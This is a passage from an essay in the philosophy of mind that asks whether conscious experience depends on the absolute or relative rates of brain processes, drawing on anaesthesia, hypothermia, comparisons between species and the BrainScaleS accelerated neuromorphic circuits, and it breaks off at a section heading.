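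Surgical patients are already under anaesthesia when the cooling starts, so a silent EEG doesn't show at what temperature cold alone would end experience. People who get dangerously cold in accidents, without anaesthetic, usually lose consciousness at a body temperature of around 30 °C or somewhat below, when the gates of their ion channels run at a little over half of normal speed. A defender of the absolute-rate claim could say that experience has reached its minimum speed. But cold also disrupts the ratios between the rates of the brain's processes, and thinking and coordination have usually failed by then. This disruption can explain why consciousness fails too.

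Deep cooling also lets surgeons pause a human brain. At normal temperature, brain damage begins after roughly five minutes without blood. If the damaging processes also run five times slower at about 18 °C, the brain should last about 25 minutes, and surgeons usually regard about half an hour as fairly safe. Some patients still have neurological problems afterwards. In *Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest*, McDevitt, Gul and colleagues (2022) reviewed 40 studies with 3,287 patients and found rates ranging from 0 to 21 per cent.

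Most patients wake up with their memories and personalities intact, so these don't depend on uninterrupted brain activity. Like the frozen embryos described earlier, a cooled brain can survive a pause in activity because cooling also slows its decay. But patients presumably experience nothing during the pause, so their recovery doesn't show that experience could continue in a brain that kept stopping and starting.

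### How propofol prolongs inhibition

Cooling slows almost everything in the brain, but some anaesthetics affect timing more narrowly. Propofol, the most widely used of these, acts mainly on GABA-A receptors and makes their inhibitory currents stronger and slower to fade.

The thalamic model described earlier uses a decay time of 8.3 milliseconds for GABA-A currents, so about 9 per cent of the current remains after 20 milliseconds. If propofol doubled the decay time, about 30 per cent would remain, and the current would inhibit signals arriving at that moment much more strongly.

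Longer inhibition can also slow down a rhythm. Imagine a group of neurons that all receive the same burst of inhibition and can fire again once it has fallen to a certain level. When they fire, they set off the next burst. If the inhibition starts at eight times that level, they have to wait

8.3 × ln 8 ≈ 17 milliseconds,

so they fire about 58 times a second. If a drug doubles both the strength and the decay time of the inhibition, the wait becomes

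16.6 × ln 16 ≈ 46 milliseconds,

or about 22 cycles a second. Tripling both gives 79 milliseconds, or about 13 cycles a second.

This is a toy model, but real EEGs change in a similar direction. According to *Thalamocortical control of propofol phase-amplitude coupling*, activity at 14 to 20 hertz increases as patients lose consciousness, then gives way to an alpha rhythm at 8 to 12 hertz. Much slower waves, below about 1.5 hertz, also grow stronger.

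In 2010, ShiNung Ching and colleagues used a model of the cortex and thalamus to explain the alpha rhythm. In their model, stronger and longer inhibition slows the cortex's rhythm until the thalamus oscillates with it, and the two then sustain each other at the alpha frequency. According to *Biophysical Model*, Ching's group thought this synchrony could stop the cortex from responding to the outside world.

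Later models add a second effect. During propofol anaesthesia, the alpha rhythm disappears from the back of the head and a new one appears at the front. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a review from August 2026, describes a model in which stronger inhibition creates the rhythm at the front. In this model, the rhythm at the back disappears because propofol weakens the HCN current (the mammalian equivalent of the crab's h current), which silences certain cells in the thalamus.

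Propofol prolongs inhibitory currents and causes loss of consciousness, but this is not clear evidence for the absolute-rate claim because the drug also changes the ratio of inhibitory to excitatory durations. In the thalamic model, inhibitory currents normally last about 4.8 times as long as the fast excitatory ones. If propofol doubled the decay time of inhibition alone, they would last about 9.5 times as long. Propofol also makes inhibition stronger, so the change in ratio might not be what matters most.

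Cooling suggests that making currents last longer isn't enough to end experience. At a body temperature of 32 °C, channels with a Q10 of 2.3 take about 50 per cent longer to close than at 37 °C, yet the person is usually awake. The comparison with propofol is rough, because propofol may prolong inhibition by more than 50 per cent and cooling also slows excitatory currents.

An experiment on monkeys supports the same conclusion. *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation* reports that propofol limited spiking in the cortex to brief periods separated by longer silences. Electrically stimulating the thalamus woke the monkeys and restored much of their normal brain activity, although they were still receiving the drug. Their inhibitory currents presumably still lasted longer than normal. If so, a brain can be awake with prolonged inhibition,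 as long as something restores its overall pattern of activity.

Communication between brain regions is a better candidate for what propofol disrupts. *The perioperative sensory–cognitive interface*, a review from October 2026, notes that the first cortical areas to receive sensory signals may still respond to them under propofol. The exchange of signals between these areas and those that interpret them seems to fail. A functionalist would expect this failure to matter, and so would a biological naturalist who thinks experience depends on brain-wide activity.

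The evidence from anaesthesia is mostly about responsiveness. Doctors judge patients to be unconscious when they don't respond, but some patients report dreams after propofol. The drug can help to show which patterns of activity go with experience, but because it changes those patterns, it can't show whether the same patterns would produce experience at a different speed.

### Brain rhythms and metabolism across species

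György Buzsáki, Nikos Logothetis and Wolf Singer pointed out in 2013 that mammals have evolved brains that differ in volume by a factor of about 17,000 but have rhythms at similar frequencies. *The brain timewise* contrasts this with breathing and heartbeat, which are much slower in large animals. A mouse's heart beats about 600 times a minute and an elephant's about 30.

A common frequency is harder to maintain in larger brains because signals have farther to travel. In a brain with the same shape as another but 17,000 times the volume, they travel about 26 times as far. Large brains partly compensate with thicker axons and more myelin, which keep the delays between regions from growing too long compared with the rhythms.

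Buzsáki and his colleagues offered several explanations for why mammals share these frequencies. Mammals have similar neurons, and the processes that strengthen synapses depend on spikes arriving within a certain time of one another. Mammals' muscles also contract at similar speeds, so brains of different sizes have to control them on similar timescales. These explanations would hold whether or not the animals were conscious, so the shared frequencies don't have to mean that experience needs a particular frequency. And if all mammals share a frequency, comparing them can't show what would happen to experience at another one.

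Some brain rhythms differ in frequency between species. Theta, a rhythm in the hippocampus that is important for memory, runs at about 5 to 12 hertz in mice and rats and about 3 to 7 hertz in several larger mammals. *A learning-evoked slow-oscillatory architecture paces population activity for offline reactivation*, published in June 2026, found a rhythm of about 2 hertz coordinating memory activity in humans, and proposes that slower rhythms may help large brains coordinate distant regions. The frequency of this memory rhythm can therefore differ severalfold between species, but nobody knows whether the difference affects what memories feel like.

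Another way to compare species is by how fast a light has to flicker before it looks steady to them. *Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks* describes the idea that this threshold is related to how quickly an animal can change its position or direction, which larger animals tend to do more slowly. This again links the speed of perception to the demands of the animal's body and surroundings.

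Metabolic rates vary more than most brain rhythms do. As a rule of thumb, an animal's energy use per gram falls with the fourth root of its mass. A four-tonne elephant weighs about 200,000 times as much as a 20-gram mouse, so each gram of mouse should use energy about

200,000^(1/4) ≈ 21

times as fast. Brain tissue varies less than whole bodies, but a gram of rat brain still uses two to three times as much glucose per minute as a gram of human brain.

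Metabolism differs between rats and humans while most of the brain's rhythms stay about the same, unlike in a uniform speed-up, where all the rates change together. If both species are conscious, this is a problem for the claim that experience requires metabolism to run at a precise speed. It is equally a problem for the claim that experience requires an exact ratio between metabolism and electrical activity, because that ratio also differs two- to threefold between the species.

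## What an accelerated analog circuit keeps and what it lacks

Living tissue stops working long before it runs a thousand times faster than usual. Some electronic circuits, including the BrainScaleS systems from Heidelberg University, always run that fast while following equations that neuroscientists wrote for neurons. In *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity*, Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues (2022) describe running a network on one of these systems, modelled on the part of a bee's brain that keeps track of the way home. The simulated bee wandered away from its nest, returned and circled it in 200 milliseconds, representing 200 seconds of a real bee's time. Tuning the network by simulated evolution took about 12 hours instead of 448 days.

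Unlike the uniformly sped-up brain, accelerated analog circuits exist, so we can check which of a brain's processes they copy and which they leave out.

### Capacitors in place of membranes

BrainScaleS models a neuron with a circuit whose own voltage rises and falls according to the equation for the neuron's voltage. An ordinary simulation repeatedly calculates what that voltage should be next, but in BrainScaleS, as Pehle and colleagues put it, "no differential equation gets solved" while the circuit runs.

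A capacitor stands for the cell membrane, because both store charge, and currents in the circuit stand for flows of ions. Let *V* be the voltage relative to its resting level, *C* the capacitance, *g* the conductance through which charge leaks away, and *I* the input current. A simple membrane and the circuit both obey

*C* d*V*/d*t* = −*gV* + *I*.

Without input, the voltage decays with a time constant of *C*/*g*. A smaller capacitor has less charge to lose, and a larger conductance drains it faster, so either shortens the time constant. *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing* likewise attributes the speed of BrainScaleS neurons to their small capacitances and comparatively large currents.

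Take a neuron with a capacitance of 100 picofarads and a leak conductance of 10 nanosiemens. Its time constant is

(100 × 10⁻¹²) / (10 × 10⁻⁹) = 0.01 seconds, or 10 milliseconds.

The largest capacitance that an engineer can select for a neuron on the current chip is about 2.47 picofarads, according to Billaudelle, Weis and colleagues (2022), in *An accurate and flexible analog emulation of AdEx neuron dynamics in silicon*. For a time constant of 10 microseconds, the circuit then needs a conductance of

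(2.47 × 10⁻¹²) / (10 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ siemens, or about 250 nanosiemens.

The circuit's capacitance is about 40 times smaller than the neuron's and its conductance about 25 times larger, so it runs 1,000 times faster.

The circuit's voltages also differ from a cell's. *Large-Scale Neuromorphic Spiking Array Processors* reports that a neuron's reset voltage and firing threshold were about 500 millivolts apart in the first BrainScaleS system. In a real neuron the gap is closer to 20 millivolts. Researchers therefore have to convert both volts and seconds before they can compare the circuit with a cell. The uniformly sped-up brain needs no voltage conversion, because its neurons still rest at about −70 millivolts.

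### What the current system includes

The full neuron model on the chip has two equations. With *V* now the actual voltage and *E* its resting value, they are

*C* d*V*/d*t* = −*g*(*V* − *E*) + *g*Δ · *e*^((*V* − *θ*)/Δ) − *w* + *I*

*τ*′ d*w*/d*t* = *a*(*V* − *E*) − *w*.

The exponential term is tiny until *V* approaches *θ*, then grows rapidly, which produces the steep rise at the start of a spike. The adaptation current *w* builds up as the neuron fires and makes further firing harder. Its time constant is *τ*′, and the parameter *a* sets how strongly it follows the voltage. When *V* reaches a fixed limit, the circuit sends out a spike, resets *V*, briefly holds it at the reset value and increases *w*.

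This model is simple but produces many of the firing patterns that biologists record from real cells, such as regular bursts or a single spike followed by silence. Billaudelle and colleagues tuned 128 of the chip's neurons to a set of these patterns, and all 128 reproduced them with only slight deviations in the timing and number of spikes.

The two generations of BrainScaleS have different published speed-up factors. *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) describes the first, which has 384 chips on one silicon wafer, up to 200,000 neurons and a nominal factor of 10,000. The review *Event-Based Vision at the Edge* gives a factor of up to 100,000 for it, but the Heidelberg group's own papers use the lower figure. The second generation usually runs 1,000 times faster than biology. Each of its chips has 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses,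 according to *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (Heinemann and Schemmel, 2026). *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (Ilmberger and Schemmel, 2025) presents a rack-mounted version designed to hold 24 chips, with about 12,000 neurons, less than a tenth of the number in a fruit fly's brain.

The table below shows some of the earlier time constants shortened by a factor of 1,000. The adaptation time is an illustrative value, and the last column gives the average range that Billaudelle and colleagues measured.

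| Process | In a neuron | On the chip | Range available on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging the membrane | 10 ms | 10 µs | 0.6 to 915 µs |
| Decay of fast excitatory (AMPA) currents | 1.74 ms | 1.74 µs | 0.29 to 538 µs |
| Decay of inhibitory (GABA-A) currents | 8.3 ms | 8.3 µs | 0.29 to 538 µs |
| Adaptation to firing | 100 ms | 100 µs | 22 to 853 µs |

The accelerated circuit keeps the ratios between these processes. Inhibition lasts about 4.8 times as long as fast excitation in both columns, and inputs that reach the circuit a thousand times closer together add up as inputs to the neuron do.

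Even an all-electronic system can fail to speed up uniformly. In Ilmberger and Schemmel's system, a spike takes 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds to get from one chip to another, however fast the model runs. When the model runs 1,000 times faster than biology, this delay corresponds to about a millisecond of biological time, which is short compared with a membrane time constant of 10 milliseconds. At 10,000 times faster, it would correspond to 9 to 13 milliseconds, about as long as the time constant.

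### Transistors that behave like ion channels

BrainScaleS leaves out the gates that produce a spike in a real neuron, and replaces the sodium and potassium channels with an exponential term and a reset. Other engineers have built circuits that include the gates, and these are the closest that silicon comes to the physics of a neuron.

Hynna and Boahen (2007), in *Thermodynamically Equivalent Silicon Models of Voltage-Dependent Ion Channels*, started from a likeness between ion channels and transistors that the engineer Carver Mead had noticed. To open or close, a channel protein has to pass through an intermediate shape with higher energy, which acts as a barrier. Random thermal motion occasionally supplies enough energy to cross it, at a rate that falls exponentially with the barrier's height. The voltage across the membrane raises or lowers the barrier.

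At low voltages, the current in a transistor depends on a similar barrier. Only electrons with enough energy enter the transistor's channel, and their number also falls exponentially as the barrier rises. The voltage on the control terminal sets the barrier's height, so the current can depend on voltage in the same way as the rate at which an ion channel's gate opens.

To use this likeness, Hynna and Boahen needed a circuit that implements the standard gating equation, d*u*/d*t* = α(1 − *u*) − β*u*, where *u* is the fraction of open gates and α and β are the opening and closing rates.

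A circuit that followed this directly would have to multiply the rates by *u*. Hynna and Boahen avoided that by letting the voltage on a capacitor stand for the logarithm of *u*. If *L* = ln *u*, dividing the equation by *u* gives

d*L*/d*t* = α(*e*^(−*L*) − 1) − β.

A transistor's current changes exponentially with voltage, so one transistor can supply the first term and another the second. The design uses eight transistors, including one that limits the opening rate, one that turns the logarithm back into a current, and four that produce the voltage controlling the closing rate.

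They built the circuit and tested it much as biologists test real channels, by stepping the voltage and recording the response. As in many real channels, the open fraction rose along an S-shaped curve, and the time constant was longest at intermediate voltages. Earlier silicon channels had a fixed time constant. The shortest time constant in the fit was about 0.04 milliseconds, roughly comparable to the 0.13 milliseconds given earlier for the opening of sodium channels, so this circuit was not running a thousand times faster than a real channel. A smaller capacitor or larger currents would speed it up.

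In both a biological ion channel and its silicon counterpart, heat pushes charge over an energy barrier, and a voltage controls how often that happens. This is a problem for anyone who says simply that transistors are the wrong kind of process, because if this process is what matters, the silicon channel has it. A biological naturalist can reply that only the biological channel has a protein that changes shape, or that the circuit has no separate channels that open and close, only a voltage representing the fraction that are open. But they then need to explain why those differences matter to experience.

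BrainScaleS mostly doesn't use this low-current regime, in which a transistor most resembles an ion channel. According to *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015), its engineers chose higher currents to make the circuits more precise, and those currents are part of what makes them fast. The exponential term on the present chip is an exception, since it comes from a single transistor at low current.

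### What the circuit leaves out

BrainScaleS neurons send each spike as a digital message containing an address. At a synapse with a matching address, the message triggers a current pulse that typically lasts 4 nanoseconds, as Schemmel, Billaudelle and colleagues (2020) explain in *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing*. The pulse's height depends on a stored six-bit number, so a synapse has only 64 possible strengths. The pulse removes charge from a wire, and a resistor gradually restores it, which imitates the slow decay of a synaptic current. The circuit has no chemical transmitter that could cross a gap between neurons or drift out of the synapse to affect neighbouring cells.

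A neuron that fires rapidly takes in sodium and releases potassium into the surrounding fluid, which can make nearby neurons easier to excite. An accelerated analog chip represents the differences in ion concentration across the membrane as voltage settings, which firing doesn't change.

In a brain, weak electric fields also let cells influence one another without a synapse. The chip's designers shield the long synaptic wires from each other to prevent stray influences, and use the capacitance of the shielding to hold the charge that represents synaptic input.

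The chip draws its power from an outside supply and doesn't replace worn parts. A neuron on it that fires constantly doesn't use up a store of its own. Engineers still have to correct for manufacturing differences between circuits and for settings that drift over time, so they measure each neuron's behaviour and adjust up to 24 settings until it matches the equations.

Learning and other slow changes happen partly in ordinary digital processors on the same chip. These processors read measurements from the synapses, calculate new strengths and write them back. *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware* (2024) shows how this works for a calcium-based learning rule. An analog circuit models the rise and fall of the calcium level without any actual calcium, and a processor solves the equations for the slower changes in the synapse.

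The circuit therefore preserves ratios only between the processes its designers included. A brain goes through its stock of ATP in about 20 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long as a 10-millisecond membrane time constant. The chip has no counterpart to this ratio because it has no ATP. Engineers could add a voltage that represented the ATP level, fell with each spike and had the right time constant. That would satisfy someone who thinks experience requires the right ratios between variables, but not someone who thinks it requires a cell that uses energy to survive.

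### Connecting real chemistry to the circuit

Suppose an engineer tried to supply one of the missing processes by giving the fast circuit real chemical synapses. Let one of its neurons stand for a cell that fires 10 times a second. At a factor of 1,000 it fires 10,000 times a second, or once every 0.1 milliseconds. Real AMPA currents decay with a time constant of 1.74 milliseconds, so between one spike and the next the current falls only to

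*e*^(−0.1/1.74) ≈ 0.94

of its size. The currents pile up until the total is about 18 times as large as the current from a single spike, and it then varies by only about 6 per cent. The receiving neuron gets a large, almost constant input, in which single spikes hardly show. In a brain, the spikes would be 100 milliseconds apart, and each current would be gone long before the next began.

The signals would also arrive late. Crossing a chemical synapse takes roughly a millisecond, which is 100 times the circuit's membrane time constant. The sending neuron would fire about ten more times in the meantime.

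Living cells couldn't supply the energy for this pace. If a cell's energy use rose a thousandfold and its supply stayed the same, a stock of ATP that normally lasts 20 seconds would run out in about 20 milliseconds. Even with enough energy, the cell couldn't fire 10,000 times a second, because its sodium channels need a few milliseconds to recover after each spike.

Each of these failures comes from joining a fast process to a slow one, so they don't show that chemistry and high speed are incompatible, or that a mind which needs chemistry has to be slow. In a brain uniformly sped up a thousandfold, AMPA currents would decay in 1.74 microseconds and transmitter release would take about a microsecond. ATP production would speed up by the same factor, so the currents wouldn't pile up and the energy wouldn't run out.

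No known tissue could run like that. Heat speeds up chemistry, but with a Q10 of 2.3, making gates a thousand times faster would take about 83 °C of warming, which would bring a human brain to 120 °C. Most of its proteins would unfold well below that temperature. Diffusion would still be far too slow, since a protein in boiling water diffuses only about three times as fast as at body temperature.

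As with the sped-up water described earlier, a true uniform speed-up by a factor of 1,000 would need a million times the kinetic energy and forces a million times stronger. Under our physics, that energy corresponds to a temperature of about 310 million kelvins, about twenty times that of the Sun's centre. Choosing different molecules wouldn't provide the stronger forces, because constants such as the charge and mass of the electron fix the strength of the forces between atoms, and those constants are the same in every molecule.

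Engineers can build a system a thousand times faster than a brain, but only by leaving out most of what a brain does.

### Slowing the circuit down

If the circuit lacked experience because of its speed, slowing it to the speed of a brain would remove that reason. We can therefore ask whether, on a given view, the slowed circuit would be a better candidate for consciousness than the fast one. If it wouldn't, then speed isn't what makes the difference between the circuit and a brain on that view. Someone with such a view could still think speed matters. They might hold that experience needs both real ion channels and the right speed, and reject the slowed circuit because it has no channels.

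Researchers can adjust the speed of the current BrainScaleS chip, as *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) notes, but only within limits. The longest adaptation time constant it can typically produce is about 853 microseconds. A model whose adaptation takes 100 milliseconds in biology therefore has to run at least

100 / 0.853 ≈ 117

times faster than the real thing.

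Some other analog circuits run at the brain's pace. Neurogrid, which *A Mixed-Signal Structured AdEx Neuron for Accelerated Neuromorphic Cores* (2018) compares with BrainScaleS, uses transistors at low currents and works in biological real time. Like BrainScaleS, it has no transmitters, metabolism or cells. A hypothetical version of either system with as many neurons as a human brain and the same pattern of connections would avoid the objection that existing systems are too small to have a mind.

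### What Searle and the metabolic views would require

Searle's argument that programs can't produce minds doesn't directly apply to the analog part of BrainScaleS, which doesn't use a program to work out what its neurons do. His water pipes are a closer comparison. They are a physical system, not a computer, but he thought they copied only the formal pattern of the brain's firing. The chip copies more than that, because its voltages change continuously between spikes. Still, Pehle and colleagues call it a physical replica of a "reductionist view of the biological brain", so it replicates a simplified description of the brain.

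Searle would ask whether that simplification left out any of the brain's relevant causal powers. If it did, the missing power might belong to diffusing transmitters, ion flows or something nobody has yet identified. A slower circuit would have none of these either. It would be better at controlling a human body, but Searle distinguishes the power to produce behaviour from the power to produce experience.

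On metabolic views, the circuit lacks a process that makes and replaces its own parts. But it has some of the features that Seth uses to distinguish brains from ordinary computers. Heinemann and Schemmel point out that its neurons run in continuous time and can't be stopped, so, like a cell, it can't wait a million years between steps. If its inputs paused for a millisecond, most of the voltages that represented recent events would decay. Kleiner cites the first BrainScaleS system as an example of hardware with continuous dynamics and fine-grained timing, to support his point that such features aren't unique to life.

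This makes the circuit a much stronger candidate in Seth's weak scenario, where consciousness depends on features like these, than in his strong one, where it depends on living material. Seth also accepts that there may be no sharp line between simulating a mechanism and implementing it. An analog circuit implements some of a neuron's dynamics but only represents others, such as changes in its calcium level.

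The chip's own processors can measure its neurons and correct their settings, and the chip regularly refreshes the stored charges that hold those settings. This is the closest it comes to self-maintenance. It is a kind of regulation, but it doesn't make new transistors, and slowing the chip down wouldn't change that. If engineers built a circuit that made its own parts, its speed wouldn't disqualify it on this view, as long as it replaced parts faster than they failed.

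### What it lacks for Godfrey-Smith and Block

Godfrey-Smith's molecular storm has a partial counterpart in silicon. In a transistor at low current, electrons diffuse across the channel through random thermal motion, so the circuit doesn't lack random motion. He would have to say that the motion must be that of molecules in water and must help keep a cell alive, and the motion of electrons in a transistor meets neither condition, however fast the circuit runs.

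He also thinks that experience may depend on brain-wide electrical rhythms. The neurons on a chip can fire in step, and their voltages then rise and fall physically, not just in software. A 40 hertz rhythm would run at 40,000 hertz on the fast circuit and at 40 hertz on the slowed one. But on both circuits the neurons would influence each other only through addressed messages, so the diffuse electrical activity that is the other half of his proposal would be missing.

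Slowing the circuit to biological speed does improve it in one way that matters to Godfrey-Smith, who worries about copies in which a process takes a millisecond too long. When the circuit runs 1,000 times faster than biology, the delay between chips corresponds to roughly an extra millisecond of biological time. At biological speed, the same delay would be about a microsecond, which is negligible when a membrane takes 10 milliseconds to charge. But faster links would solve the problem equally well, because what matters is the length of the delay relative to the circuit's other processes. Heinemann and Schemmel's simulations of a new design give a delay of about 16 nanoseconds from one routing chip to the next, which corresponds to only 16 microseconds of biological time at a factor of 1,000.

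For Block, the obvious gap is the chemical stage between one neuron and the next, because his proposal is specifically about alternation between electrical and chemical signals. The chip's signal also alternates between two forms, but both are electrical. A neuron's continuous voltage produces a digital message, which produces a continuous current in another neuron.

He also allows that some arrangement of silicon might do the same job as the brain's mechanism. Hynna and Boahen's channel is a good test of what he would accept. It plays the same role as a real gate, at least within their model, and the circuit that fills this role shares some of the gate's physics. Whether this counts as the same mechanism depends on how finely he describes mechanisms, which he hasn't settled. Their circuit already works at roughly the pace of a real channel, so slowing it further wouldn't make it more like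 one.

### What it lacks for Milinkovic and Aru, and for Dennett

The chip partly meets Milinkovic and Aru's first condition, because it combines discrete spikes with continuous voltages, although its neurons don't share a continuous field. It does worse on their second condition, that processes at different scales be inseparable, because its engineers work to keep the scales apart. They calibrate the neurons so that differences between individual transistors don't affect the network's behaviour, and they leave slow learning to separate processors.

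Electronic circuits don't have to separate their levels in this way. Seth describes how Adrian Thompson used an evolution-like search to configure reconfigurable chips for various tasks. Some of the resulting designs depended on where their components lay relative to the chip's power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, which Thompson tried to overcome by evolving designs in fridges set to different temperatures. As in a brain, nobody could explain how those chips functioned without referring to their physical details. A system built that way might come closer to what Milinkovic and Aru have in mind, whether it ran fast or slowly. Slowing BrainScaleS would not make its levels any less separate, nor would it give the circuit the brain's tight energy budget, which is their third condition.

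A functionalist like Dennett has no objection to the circuit's material but would ask whether the processes it omits affect what a brain can do. If neurons compute with their enzymes, or if diffusing chemicals help the brain learn, a circuit without any equivalent would lack those functions, and slowing it down wouldn't supply them. Engineers could add them using any mechanism that had the right effects.

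But even a circuit with all the right functions would have trouble in our world if it ran a thousand times faster than a brain, though slowing it down would help. A ball that takes one second to arrive would take the equivalent of nearly 17 minutes for the circuit. A digital computer could store its camera images and wait, but the circuit's analog neurons can't pause. Their slowest time constants are under a millisecond, so any trace of the throw would have to survive in synaptic strengths or self-sustaining activity. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* identifies this lack of long time constants as the reason BrainScaleS circuits can't interact with the environment in real time.

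The other solution is to speed up the surroundings. Pehle and colleagues describe a small robot, controlled by a BrainScaleS chip, that moves a light sensor over an illuminated surface to find the brightest spot. The robot had to respond to pulses lasting about 10 microseconds, which was too fast for ordinary motors. The researchers instead used the kind of actuator that positions the reading head in a hard drive, so the circuit could follow the light at its own speed.

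## Whether a dependence on rates could be tested

If experience depends on how fast brain processes run, some observation should ideally reveal it. In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, the neuroscientists Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) ask what experiments could show about biological naturalism in general. They use the name for any view on which consciousness occurs only in the right kind of biological system, and sort such views into two types. On Type A views, a machine could in principle process information exactly as a brain does, but only the brain would be conscious. On Type B views, biology matters because it lets brains process information in ways that no machine could.

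### An implant that changes no reports

Klatzmann and Doerig argue that nobody could ever find evidence for a Type A view. Suppose surgeons replace a part of a patient's brain that is crucial for consciousness with a digital chip that processes information in the same way. The rest of the brain receives its usual signals, so the patient behaves as before in every experiment and still insists on being conscious. A Type A naturalist thinks the patient's consciousness has changed or disappeared, but no test could show this, because every test of consciousness relies in the end on what people say or do.

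Chalmers used a similar replacement story to argue that experience would survive. Klatzmann and Doerig draw the weaker conclusion that no experiment could show that experience had disappeared. Schwitzgebel notes in *AI and Consciousness* (2026) that the patient's reports can't show that it survived either.

Klatzmann and Doerig also describe a real implant. Researchers put electrodes into a blind patient's visual cortex and produced simple visual experiences, which they knew about only from the patient's reports. Klatzmann and Doerig think a Type A naturalist must always doubt such reports. That seems too strong, because the electrodes only stimulated living neurons, and a naturalist can say that those neurons produced the experiences. The doubt makes more sense for an implant that replaces neurons.

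Type B views do make testable predictions. Klatzmann and Doerig say that to support such a view, researchers must show that some feature is both unique to biology and relevant to consciousness. For example, experiments have linked consciousness to the way neurons combine signals arriving on their branches, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't combine signals in the same way.

Other proposals start from the fact that a digital computer rounds off its numbers. In a chaotic system, these tiny errors grow until the simulation no longer follows the original. This may be a real difference between computers and brains. But weather is chaotic too, and climate models still capture its typical patterns, so a biological naturalist has to explain why consciousness would depend on the exact sequence of states in the brain.

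Engineers can build circuits that keep the ratios between the rates of a neuron's processes, and circuits that run at a neuron's pace. So even if experience depends on relative or absolute rates, that wouldn't show that only living things can have it.

### Why reports can't reveal a uniform speed-up

In a standard experiment on conscious vision, a word appears for 50 milliseconds, a pattern replaces it, and the participant presses a button 600 milliseconds later if they saw the word. If the participant and the laboratory both ran a thousand times faster, the word would appear for 50 microseconds and the press would come after 600 microseconds. The participant would press the button on the same trials, because the fast brain would go through the same states in the same order.

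Bayes's rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, shows why this result can't help. It gives

odds after = odds before × P(reports if the claim is true) / P(reports if it is false).

If the physics of the brain guarantees the same reports whether or not the absolute-rate claim is true, the reports have probability 1 in both cases. Someone who gave the claim odds of 1 to 20 before hearing the reports should therefore give it the same odds afterwards. The claim is in the same position as a Type A view, except that it concerns speed rather than biological material.

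If the brain speeds up and the laboratory doesn't, the subject's reports may well change, but so does the ratio between the brain's speed and the word's duration. A functionalist can explain the new reports by that change in ratio. The same problem arises when heat or a drug changes the speed of some processes more than others. People report being conscious over a range of body temperatures, but this limits the absolute-rate claim only for someone who already trusts those reports.

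Comparisons between species might still provide indirect evidence. In a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Christian de Weerd describes Jonathan Birch's proposal that if a biological feature is necessary for consciousness, it should occur together with independent signs of consciousness across many species. One such sign might be the ability to learn that two events are connected when they are separated in time.

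Nicholas Humphrey's view suits this test because it involves speed. He thinks warm blood matters to consciousness partly because it makes nerves conduct faster and recover sooner, which allows the necessary feedback loops to form. If he is right, cold-blooded animals should lack the signs of consciousness. Octopuses are cold-blooded and learn flexibly, which looks like evidence against him, but Humphrey prefers a different sign, playing for the sake of sensation. As de Weerd notes, the test can't be neutral if each side chooses its own signs.

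Even a perfect correlation between fast nerves and signs of consciousness wouldn't show that consciousness depends on absolute speed. Signals in a feedback loop need to return before the activity that sent them has died away, so consciousness could depend on conduction time relative to the duration of that activity. Animals on Earth also face the same gravity and many of the same predators, so they all have reason to be fast.

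### If experience changed what the brain does

Speed could affect reports in a uniformly sped-up brain if experience changed what the brain did next in a way that the usual equations omit. Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *The case for neurons*, call consciousness dynamically relevant if a conscious system changes over time differently than a theory that leaves out consciousness would predict.

They illustrate the idea with a capacitor discharging through a resistor. Warming the resistor changes its resistance and so how fast the voltage falls, but painting it another colour makes no difference. Temperature is therefore dynamically relevant to the circuit, and colour isn't.

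Kleiner and Ludwig give a reason to think that consciousness is dynamically relevant, though they don't claim to have established it. When a participant presses a button to report seeing a word, researchers assume that the press depends on the experience. If experience made no difference to anything physical, researchers couldn't learn about it from such experiments.

From this premise, Kleiner and Ludwig argue that AI systems on today's digital chips can't be conscious. Manufacturers design and test these chips to ensure they follow a specification, and the design prevents or corrects deviations. If consciousness would make a system deviate, a chip that can't deviate can't be conscious. Some faults escape testing, but they expect those to be mostly random, whereas the effects of consciousness should be systematic. An earlier version, *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial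 intelligence isn't conscious* (2023), adds that if such a system says it is conscious, it can't be saying so because it is conscious.

A functionalist can reject the premise without denying that experience has effects. A word processor affects what appears on a screen even though every transistor follows its specification. If experience is a pattern of activity, as a running program is, it can cause a button press without any departure from the equations.

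The argument doesn't straightforwardly apply to analog circuits. *The case for neurons* limits the theorem to hardware that engineers have verified against a computational specification. In BrainScaleS, no error correction keeps a neuron's voltage on an exact path, so a small disturbance could make the next spike come earlier. But the chip's messages and much of its learning are digital. If consciousness changed an analog neuron's behaviour while engineers were calibrating it, they would presumably mistake the change for a manufacturing defect and correct it.

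Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, argues that if consciousness is a computation, and if some animals that nobody can program are conscious, then it must be a "mortal computation". This is the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's term for computation that relies on the quirks of one piece of hardware and is lost with it. Calibration makes chips more interchangeable, and so less suited to mortal computation. An analog circuit that learned to use its own quirks would be a better candidate. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) sensibly recommends judging analog hardware on its own terms, rather than accepting or rejecting it by association with digital chips.

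Neither argument depends on speed. A digital chip follows its specification just as strictly at one step per second as at a billion. But dynamical relevance could make the absolute-rate claim testable in principle. Suppose experience adds a term *c*(*x*) to the brain's equation, and the term disappears if ion channels work too fast. A normal brain then follows

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *c*(*x*),

while the fast brain follows

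d*y*/d*t* = *k* · *f*(*y*), and not *k* · [*f*(*y*) + *c*(*y*)].

The fast brain would no longer follow the same path as the normal brain, and the person might stop reporting experiences. But nobody has found such a term in a brain at normal speed, so there is no reason yet to expect this.

### Changing one rate at a time

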